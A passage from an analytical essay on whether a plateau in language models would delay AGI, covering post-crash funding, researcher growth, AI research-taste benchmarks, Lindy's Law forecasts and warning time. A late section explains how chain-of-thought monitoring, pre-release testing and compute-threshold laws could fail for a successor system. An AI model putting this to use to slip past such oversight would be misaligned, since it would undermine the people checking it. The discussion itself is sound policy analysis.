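Money that start-ups had already raised would help them get through the gap. If Ineffable spent $300 million a year, its $1.1 billion would last more than three and a half years. SSI has more money but also more expensive plans, since it wants ten times as much compute within twelve months. A company that commits to a huge cluster just before a crash could run out of money sooner than a frugal one.

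Some large companies would survive as well. In the discussion of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one participant expects survivors such as Google to choose from the failed companies' researchers and almost finished data centres. The participant estimates that one company with $40–80 billion in revenue could pay for 2–4 gigawatts of training compute by 2030, plus as much again for serving customers, and notes that Google has spent similar sums on data centres for years. The upper estimate for training alone is more power than all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025.

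A crash would therefore leave perhaps $1 billion to $5 billion a year for alternatives, most of it inside a few rich companies. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts that newcomers would gain much from a glut of three-year-old chips, because the tech giants could still afford the newest ones. This is a good reason to expect the giants to keep control of language models, but it matters less for a start-up with a method nobody else is using. Such a start-up needs enough compute to test its method convincingly, which it can do without matching Google's.

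China might suffer less. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues in the Bulletin's article that Chinese investment depends less on hopes for frontier models and more on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. That would protect funding for applications, but it is no particular reason to expect more money for a successor.

### If a successor appears before investors lose faith

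Money would hardly be a constraint on a successor, and SSI's deal with Nvidia shows how quickly it can arrive. Nvidia's staff saw SSI's closely guarded research, the two companies reached an agreement within weeks, and SSI announced that it would increase its compute tenfold in a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). No outsider can check that judgement yet, and Nvidia has its own reasons to invest. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors.

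Nvidia's interest would still help a successor. A chip maker can profit from any method that runs on its chips, and so far the main alternatives to language models do. Companies that profit from language models are also already hedging against their replacement. Ineffable, which Adshead (2026) calls an "anti-LLM" developer in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, rents Nvidia's newest accelerators from Google. Google also sells SSI access to its own chips, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns part of SSI, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

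If a successor clearly beat language models at something valuable in a small experiment, these companies could redirect spending they had already planned. A tenth of the four largest companies' capital spending would be $80 billion a year, several hundred times the cost of the run in the worked example. The limits would then be chip supply, engineering work and the time between tests.

The inventors might receive little of this money. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months, and Google's researchers invented the transformer years before OpenAI turned it into a successful product. Unless the inventors kept their method secret, as SSI does, companies with more chips would copy it and do most of the scaling themselves.

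## Whether researchers and AI tools would speed the work

A company that copied a promising method would still need people who could make it work at full scale. Many people gained this skill during the boom in language models, which also produced AI tools that now do part of their job. The discovery phase depends mostly on these researchers and tools, because chips and money alone don't produce new ideas.

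### How fast the field has grown

Counts of AI researchers vary widely with the definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, whereas an article republished by NetEase puts the number of American AI researchers at just over 63,000. Growth is easier to measure, though mostly by counting papers. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted papers at five leading conferences on machine learning, language and vision. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts papers from an overlapping set of five conferences.

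| Measure | Start | End | Average growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five conferences | 2,445 in 2017 | 19,800 in 2025 | 30% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| Papers at an overlapping five | 1,206 in 2014 | 12,026 in 2024 | 26% | *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* |
| All AI publications | 102,000 in 2013 | 258,000 in 2024 | 9% | Stanford HAI |
| AI researchers in China | Under 10,000 in 2015 | 52,000 in 2024 | At least 20% | NetEase |

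Alexander called the growth in AI researchers unprecedented for a scientific field. The number of papers at the big AI conferences doubles in under three years, while the number of astronomers who publish grows by 4.3% a year, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), and so takes 16 years to double. But astronomy is an old science, and it would be fairer to compare AI with other young fields during their booms. Paper counts also exaggerate the growth in people if each person writes more papers. The broadest measure in the table grew much more slowly, and its growth had fallen to 6.3% by 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of authors peaked in 2023, although databases can take a while to record recent papers.

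The leading companies have grown much faster than the field. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within the year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grows 2x a year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at DeepMind. Epoch AI's data, cited in the discussion under that paper, give 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic, which would mean about 7,400 and 14,000 employees in 2027. Many employees sell or support products, so the number of researchers is smaller.

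In a field that grows this quickly, most researchers are new. If their number rose by 25% a year and nobody left, two-thirds of them would have joined in the past five years. They would have spent most of their careers in the period from 2020 to 2025, which Sutskever, in Patel's interview, called the age of scaling. From 2012 to 2020, he said, people tried one idea after another to see whether anything interesting happened. He expects the field to return to that way of working, with much bigger computers, but relatively few of its researchers have experience of it.

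### Which skills would carry over

Some of what language-model researchers know would be useful for almost any method that learns on a large cluster. They can split a calculation among thousands of chips, recover quickly when one fails, and recognise when a training run is about to become unstable. They can also compare two methods fairly and predict the results of a large run from several small ones. Their evaluation skills should transfer too, because people working on a successor will still need to keep test questions out of the training data and catch models exploiting flaws in the scoring.

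Other skills are specific to language models. People who select and clean text, design the rules for splitting it into tokens, write guidelines for human raters or speed up the attention mechanism would have to learn something else if the successor learned from video or from practice. This could be a large loss. Patel and Han estimate that better text has saved far more compute than better model designs, so much of the industry's most valuable expertise may be about text.

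A successor of the kind Byrnes describes would need people who understand neuroscience and reinforcement learning. Byrnes called reinforcement learning "kind of a forgotten backwater" in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates. The publication record does not really support this. Khanbayov and Kurban find that the number of papers on reinforcement learning rose smoothly from 2017 to 2025, and that it was the most common topic at the five conferences they studied until language models overtook it in 2024. Many of the recent papers presumably apply it to language models, though. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) also lists offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience instead of new trials, among the five topics that shrank most between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024.

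Researchers switch fields quickly once a new method clearly works. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, had almost no papers at the five conferences before 2021. They had about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Large language models followed much the same course. Khanbayov and Kurban call such surges phase transitions, because a topic stays marginal for years and then takes off within one to three. They also tried to identify the next ones from early publication patterns. In a test on past data, 27% of the topics that they flagged did take off, compared with 13.5% of all topics. (World models are on their current list.)

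A shortage of trained people would therefore probably not delay the scale-up phase by more than a year or two. Until someone produces a convincing result, progress depends on how many people are willing to work on something unfashionable.

### Whether research has narrowed

The best-known study of this, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), predates ChatGPT. It used a program to sort AI preprints into several hundred topics and measured how diverse the field was each year. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The result held up under other definitions of AI, sorting methods and numbers of papers per year, and a few of those versions showed a decline.

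One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is the sum over all pairs of topics of

p₁ × p₂ × d

where p₁ and p₂ are the two topics' shares of research and d is how different the topics are. The index depends on shares, so it can fall while every topic gains people. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers who split evenly between two completely different approaches, with d = 1. The index is 0.25. If the field grows to 50,000 and 98% of them choose the first approach, the index drops to about 0.02. But the second approach now has 1,000 people instead of 500.

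Research on language models has grown quickly, but other AI research seems to have grown too. At the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, when they made up 19% of the total. Papers without that keyword rose from about 8,400 to about 16,100 over the same period. The keyword misses some work that depends on language models, so the true increase in other research is smaller. Researchers also still publish on older approaches outside these conferences. Stanford HAI counts 34,210 publications on generative AI in 2024, 20,590 on knowledge-based systems, 17,460 on evolutionary computation and 11,500 on logic and reasoning, with some papers in more than one category.

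There is also evidence that language models are drawing research away from other topics. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, examined 77 computer science conferences and concluded that language models were driving significant shifts in research priorities. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed since 2022. Such measures can mislead, however. In the same paper's results for medicine and biology, most of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared when the analysis ignored 105 stock phrases. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, the topics in steepest decline lost papers in absolute terms. They include classical statistical inference and graph learning, the kind of work on basic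 methods that might lead to a successor.

The narrowing matters most inside companies. Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies covered a smaller range of topics than academic research, concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and was more influential. Companies have since become more dominant, producing over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The researchers with the most compute may therefore consider a narrower range of ideas than academics do. Academics wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024 and have more freedom, but few can run a test at 10^24 FLOP.

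Klinger and colleagues review economists' explanation for this. Someone who keeps an alternative technology alive provides insurance for everybody but gets little of the benefit. In a model by Daron Acemoglu, researchers therefore choose the dominant technology even when society would gain from more variety. A plateau would change the incentive, because extra work on language models would achieve less. Alexander says the companies already have proposals for new paradigms available, and the publication counts suggest there are plenty. But if Acemoglu's model is right, researchers will have put too little work into them, and many of the proposals will need years of development before anyone can judge them fairly.

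### Whether discoveries are getting harder

Alexander anticipates the objection that people have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries become harder, so the time between advances stays about constant. Economists write this as

rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured both terms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and progress per researcher had fallen by about 7% a year. The doublings still came at a nearly steady pace because companies kept adding researchers. This supports Alexander's reply, but it also means that progress would slow if companies stopped adding them. A 7% annual decline would then halve the rate of progress in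 about ten years. A plateau that frightened off investors could well stop or reverse the growth in the number of AI researchers.

Chips also improved through thousands of small steps in an agreed direction, while a successor would require a change of direction. The evidence on such changes supports Alexander less. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Park and colleagues which found that science had become less disruptive, meaning that new papers less often replaced the work they built on, even as the number of scientists grew. Alexander's landmarks from 1967 to 2024 do come closer together, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. But the later ones are smaller changes, and people who make such lists remember recent events in more detail.

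Each added researcher also contributes less, because researchers get in each other's way. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the eightfold increase in conference papers since 2017 would make the field less than three times as fast, even if every paper represented the same effort. The calculation is only illustrative, but it fits Sandberg's older point that some research steps cannot happen in parallel.

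### Writing code

AI systems already add to the research workforce, most clearly by programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to convert about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language. The code was for Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000.

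These projects suggest that a successor could get new low-level routines or a new training system sooner. Work that might once have taken a team months could take weeks. But a rewrite is unusually easy to check, because programmers can compare it with the old program. Code for an untried learning algorithm has no older version to compare it with. If the algorithm fails to learn, the cause may be a bug or a bad idea, and researchers can spend a long time finding out which.

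Faster programming has not yet produced an equally large increase in the speed of research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, but this doesn't measure how much the tools help them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*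 (2026). The October statement is better evidence because an index supported it, but progress could have accelerated since.

Amdahl's law explains how the rewrites and the steady index can be compatible. If programming takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 1.67 times as fast, because people still have to wait for training runs, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

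### Choosing experiments

Researchers call the ability to make those decisions "research taste". *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Current models are surprisingly good at the tactical part.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing data for pre-training. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, ran them on one H100 and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. If the best expert reached a score in 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

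Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the experts on each problem. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4, because there were only eight problems. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Newer models therefore reach a good answer much sooner, but their final scores have kept doubling at the same rate throughout, about every 15 months.

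The problems were also easier to score than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure. Someone looking for a successor would always have to work without a given scoring method. The models were also worse than the experts at judging the significance of results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is a serious weakness because a promising method often has only a small advantage at first.

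Other tests come closer to measuring how well models choose a research direction. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose, rank and forecast follow-up experiments. Another agent then tried to run all 415 proposals. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiment each model had written down first.

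This suggests that AI systems can already supply many reasonable ideas, but that people would still have to choose among them. People are not very reliable at choosing either. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, looking for pairs on which experienced researchers agreed. Even so, it estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

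### Inventing a method

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. The submissions adjusted a known recipe, combined several, or changed a component. Neither these submissions nor about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained a component that was new to the literature. This result is less damning because the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Trying to invent something is a poor way for anyone to get a high score within 40 hours.

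At the chip speed in the worked example, 40 hours on one H100 comes to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice the 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP that the original transformer paper reports for training its largest model. A run of this size could therefore be enough to discover a successor of the transformer's kind, if a model proposed it.

Automated searches have found new methods, mostly within families that people had already defined. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) reports that language-model agents ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 improved designs. All were versions of linear attention, a variant of the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less compute. The GPU time would have cost about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour.

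Two other searches targeted more fundamental parts of machine learning, and neither used a language model to come up with ideas. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, made random changes, and kept whatever worked best. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), from a DeepMind team that included David Silver, used a program to adjust the learning rule of a large population of simulated agents. On a standard set of Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed rules designed by people. These results are encouraging for Silver's approach and for automated search in general, but AutoML-Zero rediscovered a known method on very small tasks, and the DeepMind program improved one part of a system whose overall design people had chosen.

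AI tools could also make researchers less likely to look beyond language models. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI mostly helps people work faster within existing frameworks, which makes those frameworks harder to abandon. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for research, warns of "perpetual normal science", in which nobody challenges the basic assumptions. If thousands of agents run on a few similar models, they may all overlook the same ideas. *Agentic Economies* suggests rewarding agents for pursuing unpopular directions, but says nobody yet knows whether AI scientists systematically favour certain kinds of idea. Language models would be easier to abandon in a plateau, so the worry about existing frameworks applies mainly to the years before one.

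### Byrnes and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes expects language models to help with the search for a successor only in the way that PyTorch, Google and online paper archives do. He conceded to Shapira that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated what they can now do. But he still thought they struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about.

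In *Foom & Doom 1* he had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to answer people who say a much better kind of AI would already exist if it were possible. Nobody had found a proof, despite a million-dollar prize. He considered whether billions of dollars would have been enough and answered "Maybe! But not necessarily", adding that a proof could be hard to find even if it turned out to be simple.

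On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

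Byrnes's argument from the example still holds. Generations of mathematicians missed a proof that existed all along, despite the rewards for finding it, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm is still only weak evidence that none exists. His comparison with PyTorch is now much harder to defend. A language model played a leading part in solving a problem that was far from familiar territory and had been open for 167 years, whereas PyTorch has never outpaced its user.

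In mathematics, a computer can reject a wrong proof with little compute, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The search for a successor lacks this advantage because no program can certify that a research direction will lead to AGI. A finished learning algorithm is easier to judge, since researchers can train it and measure the results, but the test costs money and its results may be misleading.

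The difference depends on how well small tests predict results at larger scale. Suppose AI systems proposed 10,000 new methods, one of which was the successor. Testing them all at 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.7 million each, or $17 billion in total. A first round of small tests, at $282 each, the price of a TasteVal run, would cost $2.8 million. If 1% of the bad methods looked good by luck, about 100 would go on to the larger test, for another $170 million. Ineffable could afford both rounds today. But if the successor looked worse than its rivals at small scale, the first round would eliminate it.

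There might also be no successor among the 10,000. The Riemann proof started from an exact statement of what to prove and followed a century and a half of work on relevant mathematics. Nobody has stated the problem of finding a successor so precisely. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI could solve technical problems on the way to a new method, once someone has formulated them, than that it could decide which problems to work on.

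### Tools that would weaken the plateau

The argument from resources assumes that language models have plateaued, but the more AI tools can do to find a successor, the less plausible that assumption becomes. If a language model invented its own replacement, language models would have led the field to AGI indirectly. Anyone reassured by a plateau because they thought language models were too limited to be dangerous would then have little reason to be. If the models are too limited to do original research, the tools will contribute little beyond faster programming, and finding a successor will depend on people.

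The two ideas are compatible if a plateau is uneven, as Byrnes expects. A model could be excellent at proofs, programs and short experiments, where it gets clear feedback, yet remain unable to run a company or keep learning over years. Such a model might help find a successor without being AGI itself. The evidence from 2026 looks a lot like this, with strong results where a computer can score the work and much weaker ones where somebody has to decide what is worth doing.

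An uneven plateau would still limit the tools. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would become self-sustaining rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It also assumes that language models keep improving, so it cannot show how quickly a successor would arrive after they stop. After a plateau, researchers would have whatever abilities the models had when progress ended. They could run more copies as chips became cheaper, but the copies would not get better at judging ideas.

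How much AI tools would help therefore depends heavily on when language models plateau. If they had stalled in 2023, they would have left behind an assistant that wrote short programs with frequent mistakes. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would leave tools that can rewrite large programs in days and plan short experiments more efficiently than experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Each further year of progress would make the tools for finding a successor stronger and leave less for the successor to add.

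Byrnes writes that he is not sure he would care even if language models found the new paradigm almost by themselves, because the dangers that concern him begin after the discovery.

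## Sudden jump or real delay

Whether people or AI tools find the successor, anyone who takes comfort from a plateau needs to know how long the search will take. The time from the plateau to a full-scale system is a simple sum:

total delay = discovery phase + scale-up phase

Suppose existing data centres, software and engineers cut the scale-up phase from five years to one. If discovery takes two years, the total delay falls by more than half, from seven years to three. If discovery takes 30 years, the total falls from 35 years to 31, and few people would change their plans. In both cases, people have four fewer years to respond after the first convincing small experiment.

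### Alexander's estimate of the search

Alexander's figure in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 25% chance of a successor within three years, came from Lindy's Law. After T years without a successor, the chance of one within t more years is

t / (T + t).

With T = 9 for the transformer, the chance takes 27 years to reach 75%, which is what Alexander means when he says the law has a heavy tail.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) derives the formula by assuming that a thing has the same unknown chance of ending every year. At first, every value up to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year of survival is evidence against the high values, so the estimated chance falls even though the true one stays the same. After a while, the probability of lasting from age T to age T + t gets very close to T / (T + t).

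Ord also explains that the estimate is fragile, because it works best when age is the only relevant thing anyone knows, and further information generally changes the formula. People know a lot about AI research besides the age of the transformer. The law also has several versions. Alexander sets the median remaining life equal to the age so far, but the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law, set the average remaining life equal to it, which makes an early end more likely. The writer Nassim Taleb has suggested a different mechanism, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low. Under that mechanism, the median remaining life is three times the age.

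Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more serious problem when he applied a close relative of Lindy's Law to AGI. Researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years, since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, and the rule gave a 20% chance that they would succeed in the next 16. Davidson considers this much too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Lindy's Law gives just as excessive a chance that something new will soon be replaced. In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, it would have given an 89% chance of a successor by 2026.

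Davidson prefers to choose a believable chance for the first year, 1/X, and lower it with each year of failure. The chance of success within t more years then works out as

t / (X + T + t − 1).

Someone who gave the transformer's successor a 10% chance in the first year (X = 10) would now give it 14% within three years instead of 25%.

AGI might also need more than one advance. If advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, as in Ord's derivation, the chance of two within a given time is the square of the chance of one. The table compares these versions, starting from 2026.

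| Assumption | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's formula | 25% | 53% |
| Average remaining life equals age | 44% | 78% |
| Median remaining life is three times age | 13% | 31% |
| 10% chance in the first year | 14% | 36% |
| Alexander's formula, for an advance as big as deep learning | 16% | 38% |
| Alexander's formula, with two transformer-sized advances needed | 6% | 28% |

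All of these count calendar years, but a year with many researchers and a lot of compute should count for more than a year with little of either. Davidson found that counting researcher-years or growth in compute instead raised his estimates for AGI by a factor of two to four. The same adjustment makes a big difference here. Assuming 30% growth a year throughout, the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied published about 78,000 papers from 2017 to 2025 and would publish about 103,000 in the next three years. If every paper had the same chance of containing the successor, the probability of it appearing within three years would be 103 / (78 + 103), or 57%. If output stayed at its 2025 level, the probability would be 43%, and if output fell by 80% after a crash, 13%.

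Most of those papers are not about finding a successor, so the individual percentages mean little. But the range shows that the length of the search may depend more on how many researchers keep their jobs than on how many years have passed. Alexander allows for growth in the number of researchers, but not for the possibility that a plateau would shrink it.

His essay also gives a reason to doubt that the years since 2017 should count. If companies will not risk an alternative while scaling works, hardly anyone with a large budget has been looking for one, and the lack of a successor is weak evidence that one is hard to find. The serious search would begin only at the plateau, with T = 0. Lindy's Law then gives a 100% chance of success in any period, however short, which is absurd. Davidson's version with X = 10 gives 25% within three years, which happens to match Alexander's figure.

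### Whether the chips would last until the discovery

These estimates weaken the fourth premise, that someone would find a successor before the resources decayed. If sales of accelerators stopped at the plateau, the last of the present chips might fail about five years later. By Alexander's formula, the chance of a successor within five years is 36%, so the chips would probably wear out before anyone found one.

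This matters less if the plateau is mild and owners keep replacing their chips, or if the buildings, power connections and trained engineers are worth more than the chips. It would also matter less if companies found a successor within a few months, as Alexander expects. But that expectation conflicts with his own formula, which gives only a 5% chance of a successor within six months.

A shorter scale-up phase would moderately raise the overall odds. If scaling up takes five years, a full-scale successor within ten years requires a discovery within five, which has a probability of 36% under Alexander's formula. If scaling up takes one year, the discovery can come as late as the ninth year, and the probability is 50%. Over twenty years, the same change raises the probability from 63% to 68%.

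### Forecasts for AGI after a fizzle

Greenblatt gave his own odds in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, after another commenter argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded. The commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if the models fizzled, since neuroscience is an old field that still has not found the brain's algorithm, and called this "a big sigh of relief".

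Greenblatt answered that compute had only recently become cheap enough for experiments on the scale of a human life. He estimated that a training run of that size, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. If AGI becomes possible around when researchers can afford many experiments of this size, it should be becoming possible now. He still gave AGI only around a 20% chance of arriving within a decade of a fizzle, depending on how the models fizzled.

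At the rental price and chip speed in the earlier worked example, the run would cost about $520,000, not $200,000, but a start-up with $30 million could still pay for more than fifty. The argument is weaker where it uses the computation in a human lifetime as the yardstick. The other commenter asked why the yardstick should not be closer to the computation of all of evolution, which is vastly greater. Greenblatt gave that possibility some weight, but less than the lifetime figure, because he thinks evolution was extremely inefficient. The commenter replied that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides. Cheap experiments would make it easier to search for the right algorithm, but they are not evidence that anybody is close to finding it.

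Greenblatt's 20% is well below the 53% that Alexander's formula gives for ten years, but the two figures are estimates of different things. Alexander's is for one advance as important as the transformer. If AGI needed two such advances and then three years of scaling up, both would have to come within seven years, and the same formula would give 19%. This is close to Greenblatt's 20% partly by luck, since other assumptions would have given other numbers.

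Bouchard puts the chance of AGI within seven years, by any route, at significantly less than 0.1%. Lindy's Law would give 0.1% only if people had already tried and failed for about 7,000 years. To get the same figure from Davidson's version, a forecaster in 1956 would have had to put the chance of success in the first year at about 1 in 7,000, and Davidson finds anything below 1 in 3,000 difficult to justify. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is still a long way off. Very low odds have to come from a belief, held before the research began, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

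Specific evidence can override a general rule, and Bouchard has plenty, but nearly all of it concerns the weaknesses of language models. Bouchard's argument about other methods is that nobody can predict the content of new science, because predicting it would amount to discovering it. That is a good objection to precise forecasts, but it makes a forecast of 0.1% as hard to defend as one of 50%. Byrnes told Bouchard that he would not have bothered to object if Bouchard had put the chance of a new paradigm going from conception to AGI in seven years at "less than 20%".

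Davidson's central estimate, made before ChatGPT, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Someone who decided that language models had been a dead end might reasonably return to a similar figure and raise it somewhat, because researchers and compute have multiplied since. On this evidence, a 10–25% chance of AGI within a decade of a plateau seems easier to defend than Alexander's formula or Bouchard's near-certainty. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will take "probably 5 to 25 years".

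### Less warning

Existing data centres would shorten the warning time only if they could supply enough compute to train a dangerous successor. Suppose that a successor first impresses people at 10^24 FLOP and becomes dangerous at 10^27. Training compute usually grows 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate developers would take almost five years to get from the first level to the second. If they scaled up as fast as they did with reasoning training, roughly tenfold every four months, they would take one year. But existing machines can supply only about 10^28 FLOP for one run. If the dangerous level were 10^30, the last hundredfold increase would need new data centres and take more than three years at the usual rate, which would give people time to study the weaker versions.

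Under Byrnes's forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*, there would be little warning of superintelligence, whatever happens to the data centres. Developers whose experiments cost little would not need to sell an early version to pay for the next one, and their engineers would rather improve the system than turn it into a product. Superintelligence might therefore arrive while they were still testing, in a world much like the present one. Byrnes thinks a group with a big lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately slow down, but only for months at best.

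The inefficient first versions Greenblatt describes would need large clusters, which would make the change more visible. Expensive research usually needs outside money, and investors usually want to see results. But SSI has raised billions of dollars while keeping its method secret, so even an expensive successor could stay out of public view for a while.

Byrnes points out that many groups would rush to develop the method if it became public, which would shorten the time available. But if it stayed secret, outsiders could not measure the risk or work on making it safe.

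### Safety methods and rules made for language models

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He once checked by opening the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and scrolled past twenty posts that either assumed this or were about today's language models before finding one that fit neither description.

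Some of this work would transfer to a successor. Companies could still protect their systems from theft, restrict what an AI can do without permission, and have outsiders test it. Other methods depend on particular features of language models. Developers can look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought because it is written in words, and a successor might not think in words. They can rely on tests done before release because a model's weights stay fixed afterward, but a system that kept learning could lack a dangerous skill when tested and acquire it a month later.

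Byrnes is also pessimistic about using the new systems for safety research. He thinks inventing superintelligence will be easier for them, because it will take only a little more of the work that produced them. In his view, by the time they are good enough to help with safety, they will be able to build something far more powerful.

Laws that use training compute as a measure of danger have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Greenblatt's inefficient first version would use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times that threshold, but Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would take 2 × 10^22, or 1/500 of it. He expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system once the method was known, so knowing where the giant data centres are and what they are running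 would help governments only slightly.

A long delay would weaken such laws even if Greenblatt is right about the first version, because cheaper chips would let small companies afford large runs. Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to supervise many more people.

### What a long delay would be worth

A delay of ten or twenty years would still be valuable. Legislators could pass laws and learn from their first mistakes, and safety researchers could finish work that has to be done in sequence. Both groups could also use the language models built before progress stalled as tools. Byrnes, who thinks a great deal of technical work remains, would much prefer AGI to come later.

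The value of those years depends on how much useful work people can do before they know what the successor is. Suppose a year of work before the discovery is worth a fifth as much as a year after it. Fifteen years of discovery and five of scaling up would then be worth eight years of post-discovery work (three from the first phase and five from the second). If existing resources cut the scale-up phase to one year, the total delay would fall by a fifth, from twenty years to sixteen, but the useful time would fall by half, from eight years to four.

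One fifth is only an illustration, and Byrnes would probably choose a higher figure. He expects the successor to resemble the brain, so safety researchers can start studying brains now, as he does. Someone with no idea what the successor would look like would have less to study, though better laws and stronger computer security would help with almost any method.

A plateau would also affect how many people did this work. Concern about AI grew largely because people could see the systems improving. If improvement stopped, politicians and funders might lose interest just when they had the most time. Byrnes already complains that many people believe either that language models will become AGI in the next couple of years or that the whole idea is "stupid hype". He answers that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement.

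### A successor that continues the old trend

Alexander's preferred forecast is that a successor will continue the trend of language models from where it stopped, without a jump or a long delay. He reasons that new paradigms have taken over in the past when the old ones stopped turning extra resources into results efficiently.

He has a good case for the starting point. Companies would not replace language models with something worse, so a successor would attract little attention until it could do something language models could not. Anyone who followed only the best available system would see capability stay flat and then rise from the same level, even if the successor had been improving for years below it.

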